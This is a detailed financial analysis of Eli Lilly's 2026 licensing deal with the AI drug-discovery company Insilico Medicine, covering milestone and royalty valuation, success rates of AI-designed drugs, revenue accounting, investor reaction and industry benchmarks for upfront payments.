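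In the high case, where every input is favourable, the milestones are worth 4.5 cents on the dollar, which is almost exactly the break-even.

The payment schedule affects the milestones' value more than any input in the table. Suppose Lilly paid $20 million instead of $5 million when a drug starts Phase I, and $30 million instead of $12 million when it starts Phase II, and cut the last sales milestone by $33 million to keep the total unchanged. This moves only 6% of the money, but at middle-case odds it raises the milestones' value from $52 million to $122 million, more than the upfront payment. If the schedule looked like Kailera's, with 97% of the money in sales milestones, the value would fall to $9 million.

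The larger early payments are plausible. In drug company acquisitions, milestones averaged $26 million for completing preclinical work and $42 million for completing Phase I, according to the *Life Sciences* infographic from SRS Acquiom, an American firm that represents the former shareholders of private companies after a sale. Those payments were for whole companies, though, and milestones in a licence for a single preclinical drug tend to be smaller. Edwards found that preclinical deals signed since 2008 by the 15 largest drugmakers averaged $88 million for all development and regulatory milestones in the first disease, about half the $177 million in the example.

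So an outsider who knew only the contract's payments for starting Phase I and Phase II could value the milestones much better than one who knew every sales threshold.

### Royalties from one successful drug

Estimating the royalties requires a sales forecast. This one assumes that an approved drug sells $150 million, $350 million and $650 million in its first three years, then $1 billion a year for seven years, until generic copies arrive†. At an overall royalty rate of 10%†, Insilico would receive $815 million over the decade. It would receive $327 million in milestones for the same drug.

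The $815 million would be worth $412 million on the day of approval, and $119 million at signing if approval were certain. Since the chance of approval is 5.7%, the royalties from one program are worth $6.7 million at signing, and those from all five are worth $34 million.

That is still too high for the middle case, where only one approved drug in five reaches $1 billion in annual sales. If the average approved drug's annual sales peak at $650 million† instead, the five programs' royalties are worth about $22 million.

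The 10% royalty rate fits the ranges Insilico has given for its deals, but it would be high for a typical early-stage licence. Goodwin reports that discovery-stage and preclinical programs had median 2025 rates of 4.5% in the lowest sales tier and 8% in the highest. *Effective Royalty Rates in Biopharma Alliances* (2024) finds overall rates from 3% to more than 17%, with higher rates for drugs further along in development at signing. Using a 6% rate instead of 10% lowers the middle estimate from $22 million to $13 million.

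The next table adds the royalties to the rest of the deal. It assumes average peak sales per approved drug of $400 million† in the low case and $1 billion† in the high case. The other inputs come from the earlier table.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront payment | $115 million | $115 million | $115 million |
| Milestones | $14 million | $52 million | $118 million |
| Royalties | $2 million | $22 million | $122 million |
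| Total | $131 million | $189 million | $355 million |
| Upfront payment as a share of the total | 88% | 61% | 32% |

In the middle case, the contingent part is worth about $74 million, so the upfront payment is 61% of the deal's estimated value, compared with 4.2% of its headline value. Royalties vary far more than milestones across the cases because they depend on both approval and sales. Both improve in the high case, where royalties are worth more than milestones.

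### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

The middle case gives Insilico's drugs ordinary odds. If AI-designed drugs do better, it undervalues the deal.

For some time the main evidence was a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group. They looked at 75 compounds from AI-focused companies that had entered trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 with a Phase I outcome had succeeded, or about 87%, compared with 4 of 10 in Phase II. Chance alone could account for large differences in samples this small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97% for Phase I and from 12% to 74% for Phase II.

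Newer data show a smaller advantage in Phase I. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared AI-enabled programs at small drug companies with other programs at similar companies. The AI-enabled programs had a 75% success rate in Phase I over the latest three years, well above their peers, but about the same rate as their peers in Phase II. Too few had reached the end of Phase III to compare. IQVIA improved on the 2024 comparison by matching the companies by size and verifying that each AI-enabled program had used AI. But the AI-enabled group was still fairly small, and success rates across the industry had not changed.

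Later-stage evidence is accumulating slowly. Haque and Sai-Palm surveyed the field in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), they counted 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered trials by December 2025, of which 60 had completed Phase I and 8 had completed Phase II. A drug can complete a trial without succeeding in it. Recursion dropped REC-994 in 2025 after a completed Phase II trial, even though 50% of high-dose patients had smaller brain lesions, against 28% on placebo.

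One explanation for the pattern is that Phase I and Phase II test different things. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, notes that Phase I mainly tests properties of the molecule, including its safety and how the body handles it, which software can optimise. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and a better molecule won't help them if the idea about the disease is wrong.

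A less flattering explanation is that AI companies have mostly chosen easy chemistry and biology. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI-derived programs address established biology, where safety problems are less likely. Roland's data fit this explanation, since the largest group of programs used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. Which explanation is right matters less for valuing the Lilly deal. If the licence includes a GLP-1 drug, other drugs with the same target have already worked in many patients, and its Phase II odds should be better than average whether or not AI designed it.

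The Phase II comparison also depends on the benchmark. Several reviews call a 40% success rate ordinary for Phase II, but it would be a clear improvement on the 28.9% used here. Ten drugs are too few to show which description is right. Drugs that finished Phase II by 2025 also came from software several years older than Insilico's 2026 tools, so even a large sample of them might understate the odds for newer molecules.

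Insilico also told investors in August that none of its candidates had failed in the final preclinical studies. By then it had nominated 33 and received 13 clearances to begin human trials. If those clearances were for 13 separate candidates, each with the traditional 30% risk of failure, the chance of 13 successes would be about 1%. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the record, but a strict definition of "candidate" could. The animal studies that Insilico runs before nominating a molecule already weed out some that would have failed in the final preclinical studies at another company.

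The better rates can go into the example one at a time:

| Success rates in the example | Value of milestones |
|---|---|
| Middle case | $52 million |
| Phase I success rises to 75% | $68 million |
| Phase II success also rises to 40% | $79 million |
| No candidate fails before Phase I, either | $113 million |

The 75% Phase I rate, which has the best support, adds $16 million. Together, the three improvements more than double the value of the milestones, but it remains just below the upfront payment. The value of the royalties nearly triples, from $22 million to about $62 million, because the chance of approval rises from 5.7% to 16%.

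Speed helps less because Insilico's software saves time mostly before a drug candidate exists, and the licensed drugs may already have passed that point. But for a program still in research, starting Phase I two years sooner raises the value of every milestone by about 25% at a 12% discount rate.

### What have sellers collected elsewhere?

Past payments by buyers are another check on the example. SRS Acquiom has tracked milestone payments in life sciences deals signed since 2008. The sample in *2025 Life Sciences M&A Earnout Achievement* (Wallen, 2025) contains 466 purchases of private companies. Of these, 342 included milestones, and 242 had at least one milestone due by mid-2025.

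These are acquisitions, not licences. Born2Invest's report on the 2019 edition is mistitled *Biotechs receive one-third of the milestone payments provided for in licensing agreements*.

Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise* reports that 609 milestones had come due in 128 drug company deals. Sellers had collected 136, or 22%, and missed 443, with 30 still pending. They had received $6.5 billion and missed out on $27.4 billion. Sellers had received no milestone money in 45% of the deals, and three-quarters or more of the maximum in only 5%.

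The share collected depends on what goes into the denominator. BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008* reports two figures from the same study:

- Buyers of drug companies had paid 19% of the milestone dollars that had come due, $6.5 billion out of $34.8 billion.
- Across all 342 life sciences deals, including those for makers of devices and diagnostics, buyers had paid 9.5% of the maximum, $9 billion out of $95.1 billion.

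The 9.5% understates the eventual payout because many milestones were not yet due. The 19% probably overstates it for a deal like Lilly's, since the largest sales milestones tend to come due late, if ever.

The example is fairly close to the SRS data in the share of milestones reached. A program in the middle case reaches an average of 1.3 of its eight milestones, or 16%, compared with 22% in the SRS data. The gap in dollars is much wider, with an expected payout of 4% of the maximum in the example, compared with 19% of the dollars due in the SRS data. Much of the difference comes from sales milestones, which account for two-thirds of the money in the example. Only about a quarter of the SRS deals had a milestone for $1 billion or more in sales. For development and approval milestones alone, the example's expected payout is 10% of their maximum.

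The acquired companies also differed from a set of preclinical programs. Buyers in the 342 deals paid $99 billion upfront, slightly more than the most they might owe later. Few would pay such a large share upfront for drugs that no one had tested in people, so many of the companies probably had products further along.

Even so, the SRS figures are a reason to take the high case seriously. If Lilly's milestone payments arrived six years after signing on average†, it would have to pay 8.6% of the milestones to match the upfront payment in value. That share is about twice the example's expected payout but below both SRS percentages.

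Other details in the study suggest a lower value. Sellers' success rate was 34% in the 2021 edition and has been 22% in the two editions since. The payout was especially low for Phase III milestones, at 11%. Buyers paid $1.5 billion for them, and sellers missed out on another $12.1 billion. Most of the money went to the ten best deals, so a typical seller did worse than the average. The sample also includes only sellers who hired SRS Acquiom.

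The payments that sellers received tended to come early. Of the 136 milestones they collected, 56 fell within two years of the sale and only 8 after more than seven years. According to Born2Invest, the 2019 edition found that sellers had achieved 60% of preclinical milestones, 44% of Phase I milestones, and about 30% of Phase II and III milestones. Using 60% instead of 70% for the chance of reaching Phase I would lower the middle estimate from $52 million to $44 million.

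Recursion, another AI drug discovery company, is a closer comparison because its contracts are more similar, though it is only one company. When it merged with Exscientia in late 2024, the two had received just over $450 million from partnerships potentially worth more than $20 billion, according to IntuitionLabs. That is about 2%, including upfront payments. The share could rise because many of the programs were still young, but at that point it was below the 4% of milestones that the middle case expects Lilly to pay eventually.

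## What has been paid so far, and how do the companies account for it?

Lilly had probably paid the full $115 million by the end of June 2026, three months after the announcement, and Insilico had counted most of it as revenue. Neither company has published the payment date, so this conclusion is based on Insilico's half-year figures. Lilly seems to have made no contingent payments yet. None of the recent partner milestones that Insilico listed in August came from the Lilly agreement.

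### How an upfront payment becomes revenue

Insilico follows international accounting standards, so it first records a customer's advance payment as a contract liability. It then moves the money to revenue in stages as it hands over the licensed drugs and carries out the research.

Insilico needs a measure of progress to decide how much of the payment it has earned. Its *Annual Report 2025* mentions costs incurred, hours worked as a share of the expected total, and contract milestones reached. For example, if Insilico expected the Lilly work to take 10,000 hours and had done 7,500 of them by 30 June, it would count three-quarters of the payment, about $86 million, as revenue and leave about $29 million in contract liabilities. The result depends on managers' estimate of the remaining work, which Insilico names as one of the main uncertainties in its accounts.

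Insilico recognises revenue from its licences over time rather than at once, even though it had discovered the licensed drugs before it signed. Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) classes $105.8 million of the half-year's $106.3 million in revenue as earned over time. The company says its revenue from upfront payments depends on how far it has got with handing over the drugs.

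Insilico applies a stricter rule to milestone payments, recording one as revenue only when it is highly probable that the company will not have to reverse the entry later. It records royalties only once a drug has sales. The $2,635 million in possible milestone payments therefore adds nothing to Insilico's revenue or assets until particular milestones meet that test.

### Tracing the $115 million

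The half-year figures changed sharply after the Lilly deal:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January to June | $27.5 million | $106.3 million |
| Revenue from US customers, January to June | $21.9 million | $95.9 million |
| Profit or loss, January to June | −$19.2 million | $35.5 million |
| Cash from operations, January to June | −$36.8 million | $79.0 million |
| Contract liabilities | $2.1 million (31 December) | $29.2 million (30 June) |
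| Owed by customers | $21.3 million (31 December) | $4.5 million (30 June) |

Insilico Medicine attributes the rise in revenue mainly to upfront payments but does not give a figure for Lilly. The table limits what that figure can be.

Insilico sorts its revenue by client location. If it counts Lilly as a US customer, it had recognised at most $95.9 million of the upfront payment by 30 June, because that was its total US revenue. It would then have had at least $19.1 million left to recognise. If the contract is instead with a foreign subsidiary of Lilly, Insilico had recognised at most $10.4 million, its total revenue from customers outside the United States, and the jump in US revenue would have no obvious explanation.

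There is also a lower limit if Lilly had paid in full. Any part of the payment that Insilico had received but not yet earned would be in contract liabilities, which totalled $29.2 million for all customers. Insilico would then have recognised at least $85.8 million. These are the two extremes:

| | Least recognised | Most recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Lilly payment counted as revenue | $85.8 million | $95.9 million |
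| Lilly payment still in contract liabilities | $29.2 million | $19.1 million |
| Revenue from other US customers | $10.1 million | none |
| Contract liabilities to other customers | none | $10.1 million |

Revenue from the Lilly payment falls between these two extremes, at roughly 75% to 83% of the $115 million, because Insilico has other US customers and collects software subscriptions in advance. Those subscriptions alone accounted for $0.9 million of contract liabilities at the end of 2025.

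The lower limit depends on Lilly having paid everything by 30 June, which is likely but not certain. Insilico's August report still described the company as "eligible to receive" the $115 million, though it may have reused the wording of the announcement. The cash figures are better evidence. Adding the fall in what customers owed and the rise in contract liabilities to revenue implies that customers paid Insilico about $150 million in six months, more than two and a half times its revenue for all of 2025. Customers also owed it only $4.5 million at the end of June, so Lilly must have paid for nearly everything that Insilico had recognised. Only the last $20 million or so could have been outstanding, if the contract allowed Lilly to pay in instalments.

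The figures do not show how Insilico divided the payment between the licensed drugs and the joint research. The $19 million to $29 million still unearned may not match the price of the research, because some of it could relate to drugs that Insilico had not finished handing over, and Insilico may already have earned part of the research money between April and June. The accounts suggest only that Insilico expects to finish the work soon, since it lists its contract liabilities as current, which normally means within a year.

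Without the Lilly payment, Insilico would not have made its first half-year profit. The payment contributed $86 million to $96 million of revenue. Without it, the $35.5 million profit would have been a loss of $50 million to $60 million, not counting any costs Insilico would have saved by not doing the work for Lilly. The payment can add at most $29 million to revenue after June. On the August call, Insilico declined to forecast revenue or profit because both depend on the timing of new licences.

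### Lilly's side of the accounts

Lilly follows American accounting rules, which treat the purchase differently. When Lilly buys rights to an experimental drug that has no alternative future use, it immediately records the whole cost as an acquired in-process research and development expense. Lilly may therefore have recorded a large expense at signing for a payment that Insilico was still recognizing as revenue months later.

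That expense is hard to identify in Lilly's results because the company's purchases are so large. In its first-quarter report, Eli Lilly (2026) gives a total charge of $584 million for acquired research and does not break it down. The companies announced their agreement two days before that quarter ended, so the Insilico expense could fall in either the first or the second quarter. Eli Lilly's *Lilly reports second-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026) puts the second-quarter charge at $2.8 billion, mainly for the purchases of Orna Therapeutics and Ajax Therapeutics. Lilly does not name Insilico in explaining either charge. The upfront payment would be about 20% of the first charge or 4% of the second. Lilly may also have recorded the part of the payment that covers future research as ordinary research spending, which was $3.8 billion in the second quarter.

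The $115 million payment was small for Lilly, at less than half a day's revenue. The company's second-quarter revenue was $23.0 billion, or about $250 million a day.

If a drug reaches a milestone before approval, Lilly will record the payment as an expense at that time. Royalties come later and count as a cost of sales. Lilly already pays royalties of this kind on Foundayo, an obesity pill it licensed from the Japanese company Chugai, at rates from the mid single digits to the low teens.

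Lilly waits for each milestone event before recording the payment, so its accounts are unlikely to include an estimate of what the Insilico milestones are worth. Accounting rules do not normally require one for a licence, but they do when Lilly buys a whole business. When it acquired Verve Therapeutics, a genetic medicine company, in July 2025, it promised Verve's shareholders up to about $300 million more if a specified milestone was met. Lilly had to value that promise at once and put it at $177 million, or 59% of the maximum. A similar estimate for the Insilico milestones would remove much of the uncertainty about their value.

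### How much has Insilico collected from all its deals?

The $308 million that Insilico had realised by 30 June 2026 is 2.8% of the roughly $11 billion total for its deals. Leah Liu did not define "realised" on the August call, but Insilico's past results suggest that she meant revenue. Its drug discovery and licensing business earned $79.7 million in 2024, $48.8 million in 2025 and $103.1 million in the first half of 2026. Adding total revenue for 2022 and 2023, which includes a little software revenue, brings the sum to $313 million, close to Liu's figure. If Liu did mean revenue, the $308 million leaves out the part of Lilly's payment that Insilico had received but not yet earned.

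The 2.8% is a poor guide to how well Insilico's deals pay, because most of the $11 billion is recent. On the same call, Insilico Medicine said that nine of its 16 deals, worth $7.3 billion, dated from 2026. By 30 June, even the oldest of the nine had been running for only about six months. One of them, a $600 million agreement with the Japanese drugmaker Takeda, came in July, so it adds to the $11 billion but could not have contributed to revenue by 30 June.

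It is fairer to count only the seven older deals, which are worth up to about $3.7 billion combined. Subtracting the $103 million earned in the first half of 2026 from the $308 million leaves about $205 million earned by the end of 2025, all from the older deals. They had therefore paid about 5.5% of their maximum. They may also have brought in revenue in 2026, but no more than $17 million if Lilly's upfront payment accounted for at least $86 million of the half-year's revenue. That would raise the share to at most about 6%.

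The older deals had therefore paid about twice the share that the raw ratio suggests, but that share is still small, and much of it was upfront money. If Insilico had received the full $130.3 million upfront from the licences for seven of its own drugs by the end of 2025, about $75 million of its receipts would have come from milestone payments, research fees and the upfront payments in its research collaborations. That is about 2% of the rest of the $3.7 billion. In the middle case of the valuation above, Lilly eventually pays 4% of its milestones. The older deals could still reach or pass that level, since most are only a few years old.

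At the end of 2025, Insilico could still receive up to $189.7 million under its existing contracts, not counting contingent milestones and royalties. It expected to recognise only $4.7 million of this within a year, and most of the rest within nine years. The jump in revenue in 2026 came from new deals rather than payments due on old ones.

### What happened to the earlier licences?

Three licences account for most of the upfront money Insilico received before the Lilly agreement. The buyers were Exelixis, a Californian cancer drug company, and Stemline Therapeutics, the American cancer business of the Italian drugmaker Menarini. The companies announced the terms below at signing.

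| Buyer | Drug | Announced | Upfront payment | Headline value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exelixis | ISM3091 | September 2023 | $80 million | undisclosed |
| Stemline | ISM5043 | January 2024 | $12 million | more than $500 million |
| Stemline | ISM9682 | January 2025 | $20 million | more than $550 million |

The upfront share was at most 2.4% in the first Stemline deal and 3.6% in the second, both below Lilly's 4.2%. Exelixis paid far more upfront for a single drug, ISM3091, but that drug already had permission to enter human trials. The three upfront payments add up to $112 million, slightly less than Lilly's single upfront payment.

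Insilico's annual report does not name its largest customers, but it shows that in 2024 one brought in $52.0 million and another $24.6 million. Together they account for all of that year's $76.6 million in revenue from licensed drugs. Both must have been American, because no other country contributed more than $2.1 million. Exelixis and Stemline fit this description, and the larger customer is probably Exelixis.

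If so, the Exelixis payment became revenue more slowly than Lilly's. During 2024 Insilico recognised as revenue $42.1 million that customers had paid before the year began. Most of this probably came from the $80 million, so Insilico would still have had about half of that payment to earn more than three months after signing. It had earned at least three-quarters of Lilly's payment after a similar time. One possible reason is that Exelixis was taking over a drug with a clinical program, and handing over such a drug takes more work than handing over a preclinical one.

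The larger customer is not listed among those providing more than 10% of revenue in 2025, so Exelixis probably brought in less than $5.6 million that year, and perhaps nothing. The other customer contributed another $23.6 million. If that customer was Stemline, Insilico earned $48.2 million from it over two years, about $16 million more than Stemline's two upfront payments. The extra could include milestone payments as well as payment for research.

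The annual report also separates upfront payments from other income on licensed drugs:

| Revenue from licensed drugs | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront payments | $58.0 million | $15.3 million |
| Everything else, including milestones | $18.6 million | $8.6 million |
| Total | $76.6 million | $23.9 million |

Milestone payments on licensed drugs brought in at most $27.2 million over the two years, compared with $73.3 million from upfront payments. Insilico Medicine attributed the lower upfront revenue in 2025 to the progress of new negotiations and how quickly buyers were developing the drugs they had licensed.

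Some of the drugs Insilico licensed out in older deals are still advancing. Stemline has dosed the first patient in a Phase I trial of ISM9682, and Insilico has received the resulting milestone payment but has not published the amount. TaiGen Biotechnology, which licensed the anaemia drug ISM4808 for Greater China in December 2025, dosed its first volunteer in March 2026.

There is no clear sign that a buyer has returned a drug. On the August call, Insilico's co-chief executive Feng Ren went through the company's four wholly owned drugs in clinical trials, and ISM3091 was not among them. Exelixis therefore seems to have kept its rights to ISM3091, though it may not be spending much on the drug.

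### How investors reacted

Insilico's shares rose 13.7% on Friday 27 March, two days before the company announced the deal. On Monday they opened 15% higher but closed up 2.6%.

Converting these percentages into dollars requires a market value. Insilico had about 572 million shares after it issued extra stock in January. The shares closed at $6.89 on 14 April, the price Insilico used to value staff share awards, which gives a market value of about $3.9 billion. The share price averaged $5.73 when employees exercised options during the first half of the year, which gives about $3.3 billion. The price on 30 March may have been outside this range, so the figures below are approximate.

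| Share price movement | Approximate gain in market value |
|---|---|
| Monday's close (2.6%) | $80–100 million |
| Monday's opening (15%) | $480–580 million |
| Friday and Monday together (16.7%) | $470–560 million |

Measured by Monday's close, the gain was slightly smaller than the $115 million upfront payment. Other factors probably affected the price, since otherwise the gain would imply that investors valued the upfront payment at less than its face value and the milestones and royalties at nothing.

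Some investors may have heard rumours of a deal or guessed that one was coming before Monday. If that caused Friday's 13.7% rise, the total gain in response to the deal was about $500 million. That is more than both the middle estimate of the deal's value ($189 million) and the high estimate ($355 million). Investors may have been more optimistic about the drugs than either estimate assumes, or they may have thought that a sale to Lilly would make it easier for Insilico to sell other drugs. But there is no public evidence of a leak, and the shares may have risen on Friday for unrelated reasons.

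Insilico released weak annual results on the same day as the deal. Revenue fell 34% in 2025, and the company lost $352 million. Of that loss, $297 million was an accounting effect of converting investors' preferred shares into ordinary ones at the stock market listing, and had little to do with the business. But the fall in revenue was not an accounting effect and could have offset part of the deal's boost to the share price, so it is impossible to tell from the share price how much investors thought the contingent payments were worth.

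## Is 4% upfront low for a drug licence?

An upfront share of 4.2% is below average for drug licences as a whole but about normal for early-stage ones. The $115 million is well above the median upfront payment that large drugmakers disclose for preclinical drugs. Most of Lilly's comparable deals in 2026 had both a smaller upfront payment and a smaller upfront share.

### Upfront share across the industry

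J.P. Morgan's *Q2 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2026), which uses data from the deal database DealForma, puts upfront cash at 6% of the announced value of drug licences in the first half of 2026. The share was still 6% at the end of September, when J.P. Morgan put the year's announced value at $221.1 billion. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Year | Announced value of licences | Upfront cash as a share | Implied upfront cash |
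|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $124.1 billion | 13% | $16 billion |
| 2020 | $184.7 billion | 11% | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $186.4 billion | 8% | $15 billion |
| 2022 | $183.6 billion | 6% | $11 billion |
| 2023 | $185.9 billion | 7% | $13 billion |
| 2024 | $194.1 billion | 7% | $14 billion |
| 2025 | $271.5 billion | 7% | $19 billion |
| 2026, first half | $166.7 billion | 6% | $10 billion |

The upfront share has roughly halved since 2019. Buyers paid more upfront in 2025 than in 2019, but headline values more than doubled over the same period, which pushed the percentage down.

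The industry figure combines drugs at every stage of development, and a few very large deals dominate it. AstraZeneca's agreement with CSPC and Bristol Myers Squibb's with Hengrui, together worth up to $33.7 billion, account for a fifth of the total for the first half of 2026.

Goodwin's figures are a closer match for the Insilico deal because the law firm reports discovery-stage and preclinical deals separately. Upfront payments were 3.7% of the value of these deals in 2025 and 1.5% in 2024. Lilly's 4.2% is slightly above the 2025 figure and almost three times the 2024 figure. The database includes some medical device deals. Goodwin does not say how many early-stage deals it counted in 2025, so some of the jump between the two years may be chance.

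If the licence includes a GLP-1 drug for diabetes, as the Financial Times reported, the deal can also be compared with other obesity and diabetes deals. By J.P. Morgan's totals, upfront cash and shares came to 14% of announced value across 23 such deals in 2025, and 6% across ten in the first half of 2026. Lilly's 4.2% is lower than both, but these totals include deals for drugs already in trials.

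### Upfront dollars by stage

J.P. Morgan also reports the median upfront payment, in cash and shares, when a drugmaker worth at least $50 billion licenses a drug. The number of deals signed is in brackets.

| Stage of the lead drug | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform or discovery | $42 million (84) | $45 million (71) | $62 million (41) |
| Preclinical | $45 million (16) | $75 million (16) | $40 million (7) |
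| Phase I | $168 million | $125 million | $180 million |
| Phase II | $150 million | $180 million | $363 million |
| Phase III | $90 million | $240 million | $700 million |

Lilly's $115 million upfront payment is nearly three times the latest preclinical median and about one and a half times the 2025 median. It is close to what large drugmakers paid upfront in 2025 for drugs already in Phase I.

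The samples are small, though, with between two and 14 deals at each clinical stage in each period. The preclinical median is also unstable. J.P. Morgan reported a preclinical median of $80 million from five deals for the first quarter of 2026, when Lilly and Insilico signed, and two more deals in the second quarter halved it.

The result is similar in a larger sample. In the first half of 2026, buyers of all sizes disclosed upfront cash payments for 91 licences at all stages, and 25 of those payments were $100 million or more. In 2025, 45 of 188 payments were that large. This puts Lilly's payment in roughly the top quarter.

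For cancer drugs, J.P. Morgan gives median headline values as well as median upfront payments, which allows an estimate of the upfront share at each stage. The cancer figures below cover licences by large drugmakers from 2024 to mid-2026.

| Group | Upfront share | Upfront payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Lilly–Insilico** | **4.2%** | **$115 million** |
| All licences, first half of 2026 | 6% | median between $10 million and $99 million |
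| Early-stage licences, 2025 (Goodwin) | 3.7% | about $17 million |
| Cancer, platform or discovery | about 5% | $51 million |
| Cancer, preclinical | about 8% | $45 million |
| Cancer, Phase I | about 6% | $80 million |
| Cancer, Phase II | about 8% | $100 million |
| Cancer, Phase III | about 37% | $700 million |

Lilly's upfront payment to Insilico is a smaller share of the deal's total value than in every group except Goodwin's, but it is larger in dollars than in every group except Phase III cancer drugs.

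The cancer percentages are rough. Each is one median divided by another, and the two medians come from partly different deals. Outside the discovery row, each median comes from only five to nine deals. The $17 million in Goodwin's row is also an estimate, calculated as 3.7% of the median deal value of $470 million.

### Why the share can fall when the price does not

Suppose a buyer licenses one preclinical drug for $20 million upfront and up to $380 million in milestones. Here are that deal and three variations, all with invented numbers:

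| Deal | Upfront payment | Headline value | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One licensed drug | $20 million | $400 million | 5.0% |
| The same drug, plus $400 million if annual sales reach $2 billion | $20 million | $800 million | 2.5% |
| The original deal, plus four research targets at $2 million upfront and $398 million in milestones each | $28 million | $2,000 million | 1.4% |
| Five licensed drugs on the original terms | $100 million | $2,000 million | 5.0% |

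In the second deal, the extra $400 million sales milestone halves the upfront share but hardly changes the price. At the middle-case odds and discount rate from the valuation above, the milestone is worth about $0.3 million at signing.

Adding programs to a deal lowers the upfront share only if the new programs bring less upfront money relative to their milestones. A deal for five drugs on identical terms has the same upfront share as a deal for one. Adding research targets does lower the share, because the buyer isn't getting a molecule yet and has little reason to pay much at signing. In the third deal, the buyer pays the same for the licensed drug as in the first and $8 million more upfront in total, but the upfront share falls from 5.0% to 1.4%.

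The Lilly agreement also combines licensed drugs with research, so the upfront share for the licensed drugs alone is probably above 4.2%.

Upfront dollars have a different weakness because they grow with the number of programs. The buyer in the last deal pays five times as much upfront as the buyer in the first, but no more for each drug. Dollars are still the better measure, because adding a payment that will probably never fall due doesn't increase them. Upfront dollars per program would be better still, but Lilly and Insilico have not said how many programs their deal covers.

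### The deals nobody can count

All of these benchmarks leave out payments that companies do not disclose. J.P. Morgan's *Q4 2025 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2025) counts 516 licensing deals up to mid-December 2025. Its chart of disclosed upfront payments contains only 171, a third of that number.

Undisclosed upfront payments are probably smaller on average than disclosed ones. A large listed buyer has to disclose a payment only if it matters to investors, and a seller that received little upfront may prefer to announce just the headline value. Lilly's November 2025 research deal with Insilico had no separate upfront figure. Its January 2025 agreement with the British company Alchemab, to develop up to five drug candidates for the nerve disease ALS, included an "undisclosed upfront payment", according to Oxford BioEscalator.

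The medians therefore probably overstate what a typical seller receives, which makes Insilico's $115 million look less generous than it was. The effect on upfront share is harder to predict. Suppose there are 100 licences, each with a headline value of $1 billion. In 40 of them the seller receives $60 million upfront and discloses it, and in the other 60 the seller receives $15 million upfront and doesn't disclose it.

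- The true upfront share is 3.3%.
- Someone who looks only at the 40 deals with disclosed payments gets 6%.
- Someone who divides the disclosed payments by the headline value of all 100 deals gets 2.4%.

J.P. Morgan says only that it uses disclosed figures, so its 6% for the industry could be too high or too low. The gap in disclosure is sizeable. Among large drugmakers' discovery-stage cancer deals, J.P. Morgan found 52 with a disclosed headline value but only 31 with a disclosed upfront payment.

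### Licences from Chinese companies

Insilico does most of its laboratory work in China, so its terms might partly reflect what Chinese sellers can get. IQVIA (2026) reports that 40% of the drugs large drugmakers licensed in 2025 came from Chinese companies, up from just under 30% in 2024.

Chinese companies do not seem to have to accept small upfront payments in the biggest deals. In the first half of 2026, large drugmakers signed ten licences with Chinese companies that had upfront payments of at least $50 million. These payments totalled $4.4 billion, according to J.P. Morgan, an average of $440 million. The ten licences made up 42% of all such deals but 68% of the upfront money, which implies an average of about $150 million for sellers elsewhere. A payment of $115 million would be small among the Chinese deals. But the group includes drugs in clinical trials and leaves out every deal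 with less than $50 million upfront, and AstraZeneca's payment to CSPC makes up more than a quarter of the $4.4 billion.

Upfront shares vary widely among Chinese licences:

- Pfizer paid 3SBio $1.25 billion upfront in 2025, out of a possible $6 billion, for rights outside China to a cancer antibody already in clinical trials. The upfront share was 21%.
- AstraZeneca's $1.2 billion upfront payment to CSPC was 6.5% of an $18.5 billion headline value. IQVIA (2026) says that deal covers eight obesity and diabetes programs, including one drug ready for clinical trials.
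- The American company Zenas BioPharma agreed to pay InnoCare, based in Beijing, up to $100 million in upfront and near-term cash, plus up to seven million Zenas shares. Taylor Wessing (2026) puts the total at more than $2 billion, so the cash was at most 5%, even though one of the three drugs was in Phase III.

Zenas is much smaller than Pfizer, which may explain why it offered so little cash for such an advanced drug. The other two deals fit the earlier example, since Pfizer bought one advanced drug and AstraZeneca bought a mixture.

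Politics could also have held down upfront payments in 2026. Some American lawmakers wanted to stop US companies from sending money to Chinese ones through licences, and a buyer that feared such a ban would have had a reason to pay later. But by September, reports suggested that the US Treasury would exempt most drug candidates from the rules it was drafting.

None of these sources gives an average for preclinical licences from China. Lilly's own agreements with Chinese companies are the best substitute.

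### Lilly's agreement with InnoCare

On 24 September 2026, six months after the Insilico announcement, Lilly and InnoCare announced a research and licence agreement with a headline value of about $3.35 billion. InnoCare specialises in drugs for cancer and autoimmune diseases. It described its contribution as its drug discovery platform and research experience, and neither company presented the agreement as an AI deal.

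Under its deal with Lilly, InnoCare Pharma will develop compounds against up to five targets, according to *诺诚健华(09969):内幕消息公告* (2026), its announcement to the Hong Kong stock exchange. InnoCare can receive up to $100 million in upfront and near-term payments, up to about $3.25 billion in development and commercial milestones, and tiered single-digit royalties. The announcement does not mention any existing molecules. The companies have not named the diseases or types of drug, according to pharmaphorum's *Lilly forges $3.35bn alliance with China's InnoCare* (2026).

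The $100 million is not directly comparable with Insilico's $115 million because it is a maximum that includes near-term payments, and InnoCare must meet conditions to receive it. The upfront payment could be much smaller. If $40 million of the total depended on early milestones, for example, InnoCare would receive $60 million upfront, a share of 1.8%. Even if Lilly owed all $100 million at signing, the share would be 3.0%, still below Insilico's 4.2%. This distinction is easy to miss in coverage such as Taylor (2026), whose headline, *Lilly puts up $100M, plus billions on the backend*, gives the $100 million without mentioning near-term payments.

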